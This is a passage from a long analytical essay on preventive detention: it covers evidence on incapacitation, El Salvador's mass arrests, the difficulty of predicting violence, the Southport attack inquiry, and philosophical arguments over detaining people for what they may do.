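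Results from other countries vary far more, largely because the prisoners studied vary more. In 2001 Maryland's sentencing commission advised judges to disregard a defendant's juvenile record from the age of 23 instead of 26. Defendants aged 23 to 25 with juvenile records then served an average of 222 days less, for reasons unrelated to anything they had done. Emily Owens tracked their arrests over the time they would otherwise have spent in prison, and estimated that they each committed an average of 2.9 serious crimes a year. In a 2012 draft of their paper, Barbarino and Mastrobuoni object that tracking individuals can miss replacement, since it doesn't show whether the freed men added to total crime or displaced other offenders.

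At the other extreme, judges in ten Dutch cities could, from 2001, imprison the most prolific offenders for about two years instead of about two months. These offenders had been convicted 31 times on average, and in one survey they admitted to 256 crimes a year, committed to pay for drugs. Ben Vollaard compared the ten cities with 21 that adopted the policy later, and found that imprisoning one person under it prevented 3.66 thefts and similar crimes a month, or about 44 a year. This may be lower than 256 because some thefts went unreported, offenders exaggerated, or other thieves took their place. Violent crime did not visibly change.

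Roodman dismissed deterrence as negligible, but in the next part of his review, *Incapacitation* (2017), he found the evidence for incapacitation much stronger. All six studies that met his standards found that people who by luck avoid prison or leave it early commit detectable amounts of extra crime. He ranks the Dutch study among the weaker ones because the government did not choose the ten cities at random. He also reworked Lofstrom and Raphael's study of California, which began to shrink its prison population in 2011, and found that theft rose but violence essentially did not change.

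| People held or released | Crimes averted per person per year | Crimes counted |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch repeat offenders (Vollaard) | about 44 | theft and similar crimes |
| Pardoned Italians (Buonanno and Raphael) | 14 to 18 | all reported crime |
| American prisoners, 1978 to 1990 (Johnson and Raphael) | 14 | serious reported crime |
| Californians after 2011 (Roodman) | 6.7 | burglary and theft |
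| American prisoners, 1991 to 2004 (Johnson and Raphael) | about 3 | serious reported crime |
| Young adults in Maryland (Owens) | 2.9 | serious violent and property crime |

The studies count different crimes, and the two by Johnson and Raphael include deterrence, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The two American periods are the easiest to compare. The average state held 186 prisoners per 100,000 people in the first period and 396 in the second. As the imprisonment rate rose, the number of crimes averted by each additional year in prison fell by nearly four-fifths.

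The usual explanation is diminishing returns. If courts imprison the most active offenders first, each increase in imprisonment adds people who would have done less harm. Suppose five thieves would commit 50, 20, 10, 5 and 1 thefts a year. Locking up the first two prevents 70 thefts a year, while locking up the other three prevents only 16 and costs 50% more. Longer sentences also bring diminishing returns, because they hold many people past the age at which they would have stopped offending anyway.

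The Italian pardon showed the same pattern within one country. Buonanno and Raphael estimate that a prison year averted 28 crimes in a province with 59 prisoners per 100,000 people, 20 crimes at 100 prisoners per 100,000, about 9 at 160, and under 3 at 192, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are rough because Buonanno and Raphael fitted a straight line and measured a province's use of prison by the number of people in its prisons, some of whom may have come from elsewhere.

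Returns diminish in this way only if courts can identify the most active offenders. They can easily identify a thief with 31 convictions, but someone planning a first massacre may have none. A country could therefore double its prison population without imprisoning him. Even when locking up more people no longer prevents enough theft to justify the cost, the most dangerous people could still be free.

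### Whether prison makes people worse

Prison may also increase the harm people do after they leave. Roodman notes that prisoners can meet other criminals, join gangs and learn techniques from one another, and that they lose time they could have spent working. But he adds that prison might help some people through training or drug treatment, in which case shorter sentences would increase crime both now and later.

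*Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), a critique of economists who favour harsh punishment, cites several reviews that support the pessimists. One found that reoffending was 7 per cent higher after prison than after a sentence served in the community, such as probation. A later one found an increase of 8 per cent on one measure and 11 per cent among the better studies. Another, covering 57 studies, linked harsher prison conditions to more reoffending. But judges tend to imprison the defendants who seem most likely to offend again, so people sent to prison might have reoffended more anyway.

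Suppose that prison raises the number of crimes a person commits after release by 10 per cent. In Roodman's figures for California, a year in prison averts 6.7 thefts and burglaries. If the prisoner would otherwise return to that rate after his release, a 10 per cent rise adds 0.67 crimes a year, and it would take ten years to cancel the gain from one year in prison. A six-month sentence averts half as many crimes, so the same rise would cancel its gain in five years. If prison raised offending by 50 per cent, it would take two years to cancel the gain from the one-year sentence and one year for the six-month sentence.

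An average effect of 7 to 11 per cent is therefore probably too small to cancel the gain from holding a very active offender, but it could well outweigh the gain from briefly locking up someone who would have done little harm, particularly if he comes out with a gang's protection and no job. The reviews compare prison with no prison, so they don't show how much a third or fourth year adds to the damage done by the first.

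Italian evidence gives little support to the view that prison makes people more likely to reoffend. A 1978 study led by the judge Girolamo Tartaglione found that 31.2 per cent of pardoned prisoners reoffended, against 32.9 per cent of those who had served their full term. We would expect a bigger gap if each extra month in prison made people much worse, but Barbarino and Mastrobuoni point out that the study gave no margins of error.

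None of this matters for someone the state never releases. Others may still take his place, and he may still be violent in prison, but he will have no later years outside in which to do more harm. Permanent detention is therefore the most reliable way to incapacitate a person who will always want to kill, if the state has identified him correctly.

### Mass detention in El Salvador

In March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days, according to the National Law Review. President Nayib Bukele's government responded with a state of exception, which the legislature has kept renewing. The state of exception suspended detainees' rights to be told immediately why they were arrested and to have a lawyer from the outset. It also lifted the 72-hour limit on detention before a court appearance. Amnesty International's *"Security" Without Rights* (2026) reports that police made many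 of the arrests without a warrant or prior investigation.

El Salvador imprisons a larger share of its people than any other country. At the end of 2024 it had 1,659 prisoners per 100,000 inhabitants, 16 times the Italian rate before the pardon, and about one man in thirty was in prison. It held more than 107,000 prisoners in March 2026, according to Vanguardia's *A cuatro años de estado de excepción en El Salvador*. By November 2026 the authorities had made more than 93,000 arrests under the state of emergency.

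Recorded homicides in El Salvador have fallen sharply from a peak of about 6,656 a year. Infobae's *El Salvador registra 61 homicidios en lo que va de 2026* (2026) reports that the country recorded 114 in 2024 and 82 in 2025, and that the security minister counted 61 in 2026 up to 16 November. The police recorded four for the whole of November, according to Infobae's *El Salvador cerró noviembre con cuatro homicidios intencionales, según la PNC* (2026). Prosecutors published a lower total for 2026, 49, but it covered only the months to August.

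The official homicide count excludes suspects killed in shootouts with the authorities or by other citizens, bodies in clandestine graves, and deaths in custody. About 570 detainees have died since the emergency began, according to Infobae, more than twice the number of homicides recorded from the start of 2024 to mid-November 2026. Some died of illness, but Amnesty International reports that others had injuries that did not match the official cause of death. Human rights groups had documented 470 deaths by December 2025, mostly of people without a final conviction. A calculation of how much harm incapacitation prevents has to include these deaths as harm done in prison.

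The omitted deaths are too few to explain the fall in homicides. In 2018, the homicide rate was 53 per 100,000, or about 3,300 deaths a year. The 570 deaths in custody average roughly 120 a year, and adding them would bring the total for 2025 to about 200. One Salvadoran legal-aid group told Vanguardia that the true number could exceed 2,000, but even 2,000 deaths in custody would leave the yearly total at less than a fifth of the 2018 level. Far fewer people now die by violence, unless shootouts and hidden graves account for thousands more deaths.

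It is harder to say how much of this the detentions achieved. The homicide rate had already halved between 2015 and 2018, before Bukele took office, as Inter-American Dialogue's *El Salvador* (2025) points out. Earlier governments had also negotiated truces between the two main gangs, according to WOLA's *Mass Incarceration and Democratic Deterioration*. When gangs agree to kill less, the homicide rate can fall sharply without anyone going to prison, and it can rise just as quickly when an agreement fails. Comparing later homicide rates with the rate in 2015, or in the three days that led to the emergency, therefore gives the emergency too much credit.

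Still, the emergency probably caused a large further fall. In all of 2024 the country recorded only 27 more homicides than the gangs had committed in those three days of 2022, and people in prison can't easily repeat such an attack. But soldiers and police also moved in large numbers into the areas that the gangs had controlled, and anyone still free who was thinking of working for a gang must have thought he would very likely be arrested. We can't tell from the totals how much of the fall came from holding gang members and how much from frightening the rest.

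Other countries shouldn't expect the same result. According to American Affairs, military crackdowns in Latin America since the Cold War have almost always led to more violence, as in Mexico after 2006. One reason for the difference may be that a government that arrests a few thousand gang members leaves plenty of recruits to replace them, whereas El Salvador may have detained so many young men that the gangs could not rebuild. If this guess is right, the policy worked because it was so indiscriminate.

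Nobody knows how many of the detainees were harmless. According to an official figure in an Amnesty International press release, about 8,000 of the more than 89,000 people detained have been released as innocent. That is 9 per cent, and it excludes innocent people still in detention. The legal-aid group says 90 per cent of those who died in custody did not fit the profile of a gang member.

If the detentions caused the whole fall in homicides since 2018, they would prevent about 3,250 killings a year, or roughly one for every 29 people detained. The real number of detainees per killing prevented must be higher, since the homicide rate was already falling before the emergency and deterrence accounts for some of the fall. But this calculation leaves out any reduction in extortion, which the gangs also lived by.

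The effect on later offending is still unknown, because most of the detainees are still in prison. Some prisons hold up to three times as many people as they have room for, and prisoners have little contact with their families. If the reviews that link harsh conditions to reoffending are right, El Salvador will have to keep holding tens of thousands of people or accept that some of them will be more dangerous on release than when they went in.

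## Predicting who will do serious harm

To lock up fewer harmless people than El Salvador has, a government needs a way to tell who is dangerous. Judges, psychiatrists and police officers have tried to do this for decades, and they often get it wrong. One reason is that serious violence is rare, so even when a test is good, most of the people it flags may be people who would never have hurt anyone.

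### How a good test goes wrong

A test of dangerousness flags some people and clears the rest. Its sensitivity is the share of future offenders it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless people it clears. A false positive is someone the test flags who would not have done the harm. The base rate is the share of the whole group who will do the harm.

Suppose a prison service releases 1,000 violent offenders, 200 of whom will commit another violent crime, and it has a test for predicting which ones will, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 75 per cent.

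| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Cleared | 50 | 600 | 650 |

The test is right about three-quarters of the people, but only 150 of the 350 it flags, or 43 per cent, will reoffend. It is still useful, because only 8 per cent of the people it clears will reoffend. A parole officer with limited time would do well to focus on the 350.

Now suppose that 10 people in a town of 100,000 will carry out an attack, and that the police have a much better test, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. It flags nine of the ten attackers. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 99,990 people, which is about 5,000, so only about one flagged person in 560 is an attacker. The general formula is

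*share of flagged people who are dangerous = b × sensitivity ÷ [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)]*

where *b* is the base rate. When *b* is tiny, the false positives swamp everything else. For half of the flagged people in the town to be attackers, the test could flag only nine harmless people, which would take a specificity of 99.991 per cent.

The police could also set a stricter threshold. If they flagged only people with extreme scores, they might catch five of the ten attackers and flag 500 other people. This would improve the odds that a flagged person is an attacker to about one in 100, but it would miss half of the attackers. How many false positives are tolerable depends on what happens to the people flagged. An officer could perhaps briefly visit 5,000 people over a few years, but imprisoning them all to stop nine attackers would be harder to justify.

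### What risk instruments have achieved

Secure hospitals and parole boards often use structured instruments, lists of risk factors that an assessor scores. As *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* explains, some factors are facts about the past that hardly change, such as a young age at first offence or a history of drug use. Others can change within weeks, such as psychiatric symptoms, current drinking or whether a patient follows treatment. The HCR-20, a well-known instrument, covers both kinds in its 20 items.

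Psychologists have collected a lot of data on these instruments. A 2012 meta-analysis by Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples with 24,827 people. But *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), which Fazel co-wrote, still called the extent and quality of the evidence uncertain. Researchers have also tested the instruments mainly on offenders and on patients in secure hospitals, among whom violence is fairly common, so a score may mean little for a student with no record.

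In 2001, when the British government was planning to detain people with what it called dangerous and severe personality disorder, researchers calculated that it would have to detain six of them to prevent one violent act. They based this on the supposed rate of violence in the group and on the 21 studies with enough data to calculate sensitivity and specificity. In the first worked case above, the number is 2.3 (350 ÷ 150). The same 75 per cent test would give six if about 6 per cent of the group, rather than 20 per cent, were going to be violent.

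The researchers expected that more than six people would really have to be held to prevent one violent act. Instruments are less accurate for people unlike those they were validated on, and assessors don't always have all the information they need. Predicting over shorter periods did not help. Far more people would have to be held to prevent one killing, because a "violent act" need not be serious.

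### People whom courts released anyway

A prediction of violence is hard to check once the state has acted on it. A man who spends the rest of his life in a cell can't show that he would have been harmless outside. Researchers therefore learn most from cases where experts called people dangerous but a court freed them for legal reasons.

In 1966, after the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of the prisoner Johnnie Baxstrom, New York had to move 967 patients out of its hospitals for the criminally insane. They were considered the most dangerous psychiatric patients in the state. According to *Kriminalprognose und Legalbewährung*, a review by the German criminologist Michael Alex, 24 of the 920 men among them (2.6 per cent) went back, 13 as dangerous mental patients and 11 to special institutions after committing offences.

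This figure understates how violent the men were, because it counts only those who went back, and most of the patients had moved first to ordinary mental hospitals, where staff could still restrain them. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the belief that all of them needed maximum security. A similar ruling in Pennsylvania in 1971, the Dixon case, freed 438 mentally disordered offenders whom experts considered dangerous, and 14 per cent of them were violent within four years.

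The most detailed evidence comes from Germany, where the law at one time allowed prosecutors to ask courts to keep a prisoner detained after his sentence ended. Courts refused many of these requests, often because the law required new facts and the signs of danger were already known at the trial. Alex (2015), in *Risikofaktoren für gravierende Rückfalldelinquenz*, followed 121 people who were released between 2002 and 2009 after such requests failed. Of these, 58 had no new conviction. Nineteen, or 15.7 per cent, committed another serious violent or sexual crime, and one of them was sentenced to 13 years for attempted murder and rape. Most of the serious crimes happened within 18 months of release.

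| Group | People | Outcome counted | Share | People held per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxstrom men, New York | 920 | return to a secure institution | 2.6% | 38 |
| Dixon patients, Pennsylvania | 438 | violence within four years | 14% | 7 |
| Germans released 2002 to 2009 | 121 | serious violent or sexual crime | 15.7% | 6 |
| Smaller German group | 25 | new prison term of at least a year | 28% | 4 |

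The last column assumes that the state would have kept holding everyone in the group for as long as the researchers followed them. The smaller German group comes from a study by Müller and Stolpmann of similar failed requests, and may include some of the same people. The figures for the Dixon patients and the larger German group are close to the British estimate of six.

Alex points out that ordinary prisoners commit serious new crimes at about the same rate as his 121, and he concludes that experts greatly overestimate danger. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because the 121 were 43 on average when they left prison. Most offenders commit fewer crimes by that age, so the 121 may still have been more dangerous than other people their age. Convictions also miss unreported crimes, and the sample leaves out the prisoners whom courts detained, who may have been more dangerous.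 Even so, the rate would have to more than triple for the forecast to be right about half of the 121.

The courts sometimes made the opposite mistake and released men who were still dangerous. In one of the 19 cases, the recorded reason for the release was that the man posed no danger, but he later attempted serious sexual abuse of a child. In another, the reasons included that there was no danger of violence, but the man later committed a rape.

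The 19 did not differ from the other 102 in their psychiatric diagnoses or in how dangerous the experts had rated them, but they had more serious criminal records. At their earlier trials, 17 of them had already met the formal conditions for preventive detention, and all seven who were convicted again of sexually abusing children had substantial earlier convictions for the same crime. Pistone (2012), in a critical review of Fazel's meta-analysis, had argued that psychologists would predict violence better if they also considered personality traits. The German results don't support that idea, but 19 people is a small sample, and danger ratings can't separate people very well in a group where almost everyone was rated dangerous.

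Researchers hoped for a cleaner test of forecasts of dangerousness after the European Court of Human Rights decided *M v. Germany* in December 2009. Germany had abolished its ten-year limit on a first term of preventive detention in 1998, and the court ruled that applying this change to people already detained was unlawful. Elz (2014), in *Rückwirkungsverbot und Sicherungsverwahrung*, studied 84 men in the same position as M. Courts released 65 of them, but only 19 as a direct result of the ruling, and some of those 19 had been close to release two years earlier. Judges released most of the others only after considering whether they were still dangerous. Thirteen of the 65 went straight into another closed institution. Alex reports that people released after the ruling reoffended even less than his own group, but this is weak evidence against the original forecasts, because many of the men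 were no longer forecast to be dangerous.

After the ruling, German law made further detention depend on a mental disorder that causes the danger. The criminal lawyer Hauke Brettel warns that this invites circular reasoning, in which an expert infers a severe disorder from how dangerous a man seems, then treats the disorder as evidence that he is dangerous. Experts also have a reason to overestimate danger. As Alex says, someone who predicts a relapse is safe from blame if it happens. If the man stays in prison, nobody finds out that he would have been harmless, but a killing by someone an expert declared safe will be widely known.

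### From scores to warning signs

Statistics of this kind are little help against a person planning a first massacre, who may have no record to score. In threat assessment, assessors start with someone who has already worried another person, and judge whether he is moving towards an attack. They look for warning behaviour, such as an obsession with a grievance or with earlier killers, attempts to get weapons, and visits to a possible target. They pay particular attention to leakage, which means telling other people about a plan. The US Secret Service developed much of this approach to protect politicians, and the Secret Service and the FBI have since applied it to attacks on schools and other public places.

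The odds are better here because investigators can combine pieces of information. Suppose that in the town with ten future attackers, five of them tell somebody beforehand, while 100 other residents say something similar without meaning it. If the police hear of all 105, about one in 21 is a real attacker. Looking more closely, they find that four of the five attackers have been trying to get weapons, as have five of the other 100. That leaves nine people, including four attackers. Officers can make such enquiries about 105 people but not about 100,000. However, they have missed six of the ten attackers, five because they told nobody and one because he hid his search for a weapon.

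These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to get. Researchers who study past attackers can count how many gave warnings, which measures sensitivity. But those studies don't show how many harmless people say or do the same things, and without that number nobody can calculate how likely someone who gives a warning is to attack. Prevented attacks are also hard to count. If the police arrest a teenager who has a gun and a list of victims, they have probably prevented harm, but some people with such plans would have given up on their own. The number of averted plots the police know about is therefore an upper limit on how many of those plots would have become attacks.

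### The Southport attack

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He murdered three girls, aged six, seven and nine, and injured ten other people. A public inquiry under Sir Adrian Fulford published its first report on 13 April 2026 (5 Essex Chambers, *Southport Inquiry's first Report published*, 2026).

The authorities had known the Southport attacker for years. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood listed their contacts with him in *The Southport Inquiry*, her statement to Parliament. Lancashire Police had responded to five calls to his home. He had been convicted of a violent assault and had been in contact with a youth offending team, social workers and children's mental health services. Prevent, the government programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, had received three referrals about him. In March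 2022 police found him on a bus with a knife, and he admitted wanting to stab someone. According to Mersey Reporter (2026), they neither arrested him nor searched his home.

Exchange Chambers' *Southport Inquiry* reports the central finding that the boy responsible for the attack had shown a clear and high risk of violence since October 2019 and that no agency took overall responsibility for it. Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk* gives one example. In December 2019 a police community safety team thought Prevent would take the lead once it had a referral. But Prevent declined three times to send the case to Channel, a panel of several agencies that could have assessed the boy and managed the risk. Mahmood told Parliament that officials thought him unsuitable because he had no fixed ideology, contrary to the guidance at the time. His autism diagnosis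 also led professionals to focus on his vulnerability and neglect the danger he posed to others.

Prevent considered each referral by itself, which can understate the risk. Suppose that one in 10,000 young people will become an attacker, and that a certain warning sign is ten times as common among future attackers as among others. A boy who shows it has a risk of about one in 1,000, which hardly justifies a large effort. If he shows three such signs, and they are independent of one another, his risk is about one in 11. Someone who assesses each sign separately will put the risk at one in 1,000 each time and close the case. Real referrals are seldom independent, since the same behaviour may alarm both a teacher and a social worker, so the true risk would be lower than one in 11. But three referrals, a conviction for violence and a knife on a bus are plainly stronger evidence together than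 any one of them alone.

*Southport Inquiry* (Arrowsmith, 2026) reports Fulford's conclusion that the attack "could have been - and should have been - prevented". This conclusion calls for some caution, because anyone who works backwards from a killer will find warnings. To judge how clear the warnings were at the time, we would need to know how many other boys had files like the attacker's and hurt nobody, which an inquiry into one attack is not designed to find out.

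The criticism of what happened on the bus does not depend on any forecast, though. Carrying a knife in public without good reason is already a crime in England, and Lancashire Police have accepted that they could have arrested the boy. He had also said what he wanted to do, whereas the father in *Kurt v Austria* had seemed calm and cooperative to the police. According to Mahmood, the boy's parents knew that he was dangerous and did not cooperate with the authorities, so the people best placed to see the danger were not reporting it.

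The government has since reviewed Prevent's thresholds and now requires a senior official to approve the closing of a case. It also plans to create a new offence, because the law did not cover planning an attack without an underlying ideology. That would let the police act on what a person has already done to prepare, which is easier to prove than what he will do. The second phase of the inquiry is due to recommend by spring 2027 how the state should deal with people fixated on violence. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* (2026) argues that ordinary safeguarding work is far less planned and rigorous than counter-terrorism, and that information grew weaker as agencies passed it around. Better records and a clear lead agency should improve accuracy without much harm to anyone. Lower thresholds, however, will bring in more boys who would never have attacked anybody.

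### Hidden intentions

The Southport attacker didn't hide his wish to stab someone, but other people do hide such wishes. A prisoner who wants parole has good reason to say he has changed, and a plotter questioned by police has good reason to say he was joking. Their interviewers have to decide whether to believe them.

People are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without special training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths, so they tended to believe what they heard.

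Suppose that 100 prisoners tell a parole board that they have given up violence, and 20 of them are lying. A board with average skill disbelieves 9 of the 20 liars and 31 of the 80 who are telling the truth. Of the 40 prisoners it disbelieves, 23 per cent are lying, compared with 18 per cent of those it believes and 20 per cent of the whole group, so the board has learned almost nothing from the interviews.

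Experience doesn't appear to help people detect lies. An analysis of 108 studies with 16,537 people found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students, and that people who felt sure of their judgement were no more accurate than those who didn't. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found that whether a lie is detected depends more on the liar than on the person judging. Some people look honest whatever they say, and volunteers believed such people when they lied more often than they believed truthful people who made a bad impression. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying. A clumsy but truthful prisoner is therefore at a disadvantage against a fluent liar.

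Lying is easier in most of these studies than it would be in a police enquiry, where a detective can usually check a story against phone records or witnesses and has more than a few minutes to do it. That is a reason to rely on such checks and give little weight to how sincere somebody seems. A criminal record is also much harder to fake than remorse, which may partly explain why records separated the German reoffenders from the rest when the experts' ratings did not. Investigators have very little to check when someone has no record and tells nobody about his plans.

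## Whether it is right to restrain people for what they may do

Preventive detention means holding a person for what others expect him to do, not for what he has done. Better forecasts would remove only one of the objections to it. Even if someone is going to commit a murder next year, he has not committed it yet, and if the state locks him up today, it takes away the liberty of a person who may have broken no law or may have already served his sentence for breaking one.

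### The quarantine argument

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso defend some detention of this kind by comparing it with quarantine. Both doubt that people have the sort of free will that would make a criminal deserve to suffer, so they need a reason for locking people up that does not depend on desert. Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, builds on a comparison that Ferdinand Schoeman made in 1979. The argument has four steps:

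1. A state may isolate the carrier of a deadly infectious disease to protect other people, even if she is not to blame for carrying it.
2. Some people threaten others as seriously as such a carrier does.
3. The state may therefore isolate them too, whether or not they are to blame for being dangerous.
4. It may use only the least restriction that protects others, and it must look after the people it holds and try to make them safe to release.

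Few people would reject the premise about disease. Pereboom's example is a child who caught a deadly virus before she was born. She has done nothing wrong, but doctors may still keep her away from people she could infect. Since the argument doesn't depend on blaming her, someone who firmly believes in free will can accept it too.

The comparison between the carrier and the dangerous person is weaker. A laboratory can often tell whether someone has a virus and when it has gone, and most quarantines are short. Suppose a state has to isolate six people to prevent one serious case of a disease, the same number as in the British estimate for violent acts. Quarantining them for two weeks would take away 84 days of liberty in total, while detaining them for ten years would take away 60 years. Pereboom suggests that the case for detention may be stronger than the case for quarantine, because it is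 worse to be the victim of an injustice than of a natural threat. But it would have to be far worse to justify holding people 260 times as long.

The requirement of least restriction makes the argument milder than it sounds. A moderately dangerous disease might not justify quarantine, and moderately serious criminal tendencies might not justify detention. If an ankle monitor would stop a shoplifter, protecting the public gives no reason to imprison him. The state also must not make detention unpleasant on purpose. A man who killed the father who had beaten him for years, and who has no wish to hurt anyone else, would have to go free soon after his arrest. This follows from holding people only to protect others, though many people would find it outrageous.

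Elzein (2021), in *Deterrence and Self-Defence*, cites some evidence that dangerous people are as likely to commit crimes in prison as outside it. If so, detention protects the public by exposing other prisoners to the danger, and someone who thinks that no prisoner deserves to be harmed can't easily call that an improvement. Elzein adds that there are few such studies, and that prisoners in Norway commit far fewer crimes than those in Britain or America. Her point therefore seems to be a stronger argument for safer prisons than against detention itself.

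### People who have done nothing yet

Doctors don't wait until a carrier has infected somebody, so if dangerous people are like carriers, it is not obvious why the police should wait for a first crime. The philosopher Kelly McCormick raised this objection against Caruso. She argued that if nobody deserves punishment, a murderer is as innocent as everyone else, so innocence can't be what protects people who have not offended. She feared that a state that took Caruso's argument seriously could lock up children who show signs of psychopathy.

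Caruso (2023), in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons*, replies that innocence can also mean not having caused a crime, a sense that has nothing to do with desert. Innocence in this sense gives the state a reason to make sure it has caught the right person. But it doesn't explain why the state may not hold someone who is going to be dangerous, since the child with the virus is also innocent in this sense.

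Caruso therefore adds that governments would probably misuse a power to detain people who have committed no crime, that screening people for violent tendencies could be seriously invasive, and that the available methods flag too many harmless people. He also adopts a "presumption of harmlessness" from Jean Floud and Warren Young, who argued in 1981 that it should protect anyone without a conviction from preventive detention, just as the presumption of innocence protects them from punishment.

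Most of these reasons weaken as forecasts improve. If a simple blood test could predict murder almost perfectly, only the worry about misuse and a general respect for liberty would remain. Caruso discusses a man who has been drugged against his will, and whom the drug will almost certainly cause to commit a murder within a week. There is no antidote, and the man is too strong for monitoring alone to stop him. Caruso would detain him for the week, and so would the defenders of deserved punishment whom he has asked.

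But Caruso says this is justified because the drug has destroyed the man's ability to respond to reasons, and that certainty alone would not be enough. A sane adult who is thinking about murder might still listen to a friend, get scared or change his mind, so Caruso would leave him free. He concedes that harm could be certain enough in an imaginary case to justify restraining even a sane adult, but doubts that it is in real cases.

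### Whether a person can still choose otherwise

In his answer about the drugged man, Caruso concedes a good deal to another objection, that preventive detention treats responsible adults as hazards. A virus spreads whatever its carrier decides, but a man with a violent past will attack someone only if he chooses to, and until then he can choose not to. If the state detains him because he will probably choose badly, it treats him as though he had no choice.

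The law traditionally reflected this difference. Corrado's *Responsibility and Control* describes a rule under which the state may punish only people who understand and control their actions, and may detain people for being dangerous only if they lack that understanding or control. A sane burglar is released after serving his sentence, even if he is likely to burgle again. A man who kills because of a delusion is kept in a hospital for as long as he is dangerous.

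A 1994 Kansas law broke with this rule. It allowed the state to detain certain sexual offenders after their prison terms ended, for as long as they remained dangerous, even though they had been sane enough to punish. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), in which the offender admitted that he could not control his behaviour. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the state had not shown any lack of control, so the court sent the case back for a decision on that point. Under these rulings, a state that uses such a law to detain someone must show both that he is dangerous and that his self-control is impaired.

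It is doubtful whether anyone can tell a person who can't control himself from one who doesn't try. American psychiatrists wrote in 1983 that the line between an irresistible impulse and an impulse not resisted was probably no sharper than the line between twilight and dusk. Partly because of such doubts, many states stopped accepting loss of control as a form of legal insanity. Corrado counts 30 states that accepted it in 1980 and 15 in 2004. A state that doesn't accept it may imprison a man despite his claim that he could not help himself, then keep him locked up after his sentence on the grounds that he can't control himself.

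Corrado discusses two proposals for avoiding this. Stephen Morse would return to the traditional rule, so that sane offenders would serve their sentences and then go free. Christopher Slobogin would let the state detain people whom threats cannot deter. That would cover the attackers with nothing to lose, but Corrado objects that it would also cover hardened criminals and people merely accused of terrorism. By 2005, *Hendricks* had already been part of the argument for indefinitely detaining American citizens accused of terrorism. Corrado thinks it makes sense to speak of lacking control, but that if some offenders do lack it, we should ask whether it is right to punish them at all.

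The rule in *Hendricks* and *Crane* has an odd result for people who deliberately harm others. Suppose two men in Kansas are finishing ten-year sentences for sexual violence and are equally likely to attack again. One says his urges overwhelm him. The other says calmly that he has thought it over and means to do it again. The state can keep the first man confined but has to release the second, unless it can convict him of something new. If the only aim were to protect the public, this would be backwards, because the calm man will probably plan better. The rule makes sense only if the law should respect his ability to choose, even when he says he will choose to attack again.

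Caruso gives less weight to a person's ability to respond to reasons once that person has committed a crime. McCormick asked him about a student who drugs and sexually assaults another student, spends a year in a comfortable prison and returns to the same college. Caruso answered that the state should keep holding the man if he were still a serious threat after a year, and that if it released him, it could still bar him from the college. But this student can respond to reasons as well as anyone who has never offended. His crime makes it easier to predict what he will do, but it does not take away his ability to do otherwise. Caruso could reply that a person who commits a serious crime loses the presumption of harmlessness. That seems right for some years after the crime, but less convincing after twenty.

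### Self-defence and the use of people to deter others

Pereboom bases the quarantine argument on the right of self-defence, which permits only the minimum harm needed to stop an attack. In one of his examples, a householder with a golf club confronts an intruder who means to kill him. The householder may threaten to knock the intruder out, and may do it if the intruder attacks. But if the intruder trips and the householder ties him up, the householder may no longer hit him.

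The example is a reply to Daniel Farrell, who tried to justify punishment itself as self-defence. Farrell argued that if we may threaten an attacker with the minimum harm that would deter him, we may carry out the threat when he attacks, and that the state can do both on our behalf. Pereboom answers that a prisoner is in the same position as the tied-up intruder. Isolating him is enough to protect everyone else, so self-defence doesn't justify making him suffer as well.

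Holding someone to deter other people is even harder to justify. Victor Tadros distinguishes between harming a person to remove the threat he poses and harming him to deal with threats from others. Suppose a robber would be safe to release after two years, but a ten-year sentence would deter several other people from robbery. Holding him for the first two years would protect the public from him, but after that he would be held only as a warning to others.

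Pereboom thinks there is a strong presumption, though not an absolute ban, against confining offenders for a long time to deter others. He would allow a somewhat harsher penalty than protection requires, such as a fine or a few months in prison, if it deterred many more people or made deterrence much cheaper, and if the offender could still live a reasonably good life afterwards. He also notes that detaining violent offenders to protect the public deters some people without any added penalty, since those who learn of it may decide against violence.

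Elzein doubts that this distinction matters so much. Detention also burdens one person for the safety of others, and if attackers suffered no consequences, everyone would be more exposed to the next attack. Her own objection to deterrent punishment is that self-defence justifies harm only when nothing less harmful would work. There may be no alternative to containing someone who is already dangerous. But a government that wants to prevent crime in general has many milder methods, and it can't claim that deterrent punishment is necessary if it keeps failing to use them. This objection is weaker where the milder methods are less effective. Reducing poverty may prevent a lot of theft, but it may do little to stop a man who is set on killing his wife.

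A state that accepted Pereboom's limits would probably lose little deterrence. It would have to give up long sentences meant only to frighten others, but most of the evidence suggests that these deter few people. It could still try to catch more offenders, which deters crime better.

### England's indeterminate sentence

From 2005 to 2012, courts in England and Wales could sentence serious offenders they judged dangerous to Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP), which put much of the quarantine argument into practice. The judge set a minimum term, called the tariff, but no release date. Once the tariff had run out, the state held the prisoner for what he might do, until the Parole Board decided that he was safe to release.

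Courts used the sentence heavily. The number of IPP prisoners rose from 24 in June 2005 to 6,078 in June 2012, when they made up about one prisoner in 14, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026). Mayhew writes in *Who should be released first from Britain's overcrowded prisons?* that more than 8,000 people received the sentence in total. He objects that courts gave it to anyone they considered dangerous, so people who had stolen a phone or fought in the street got the same open-ended sentence as rapists. Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but only for new cases.

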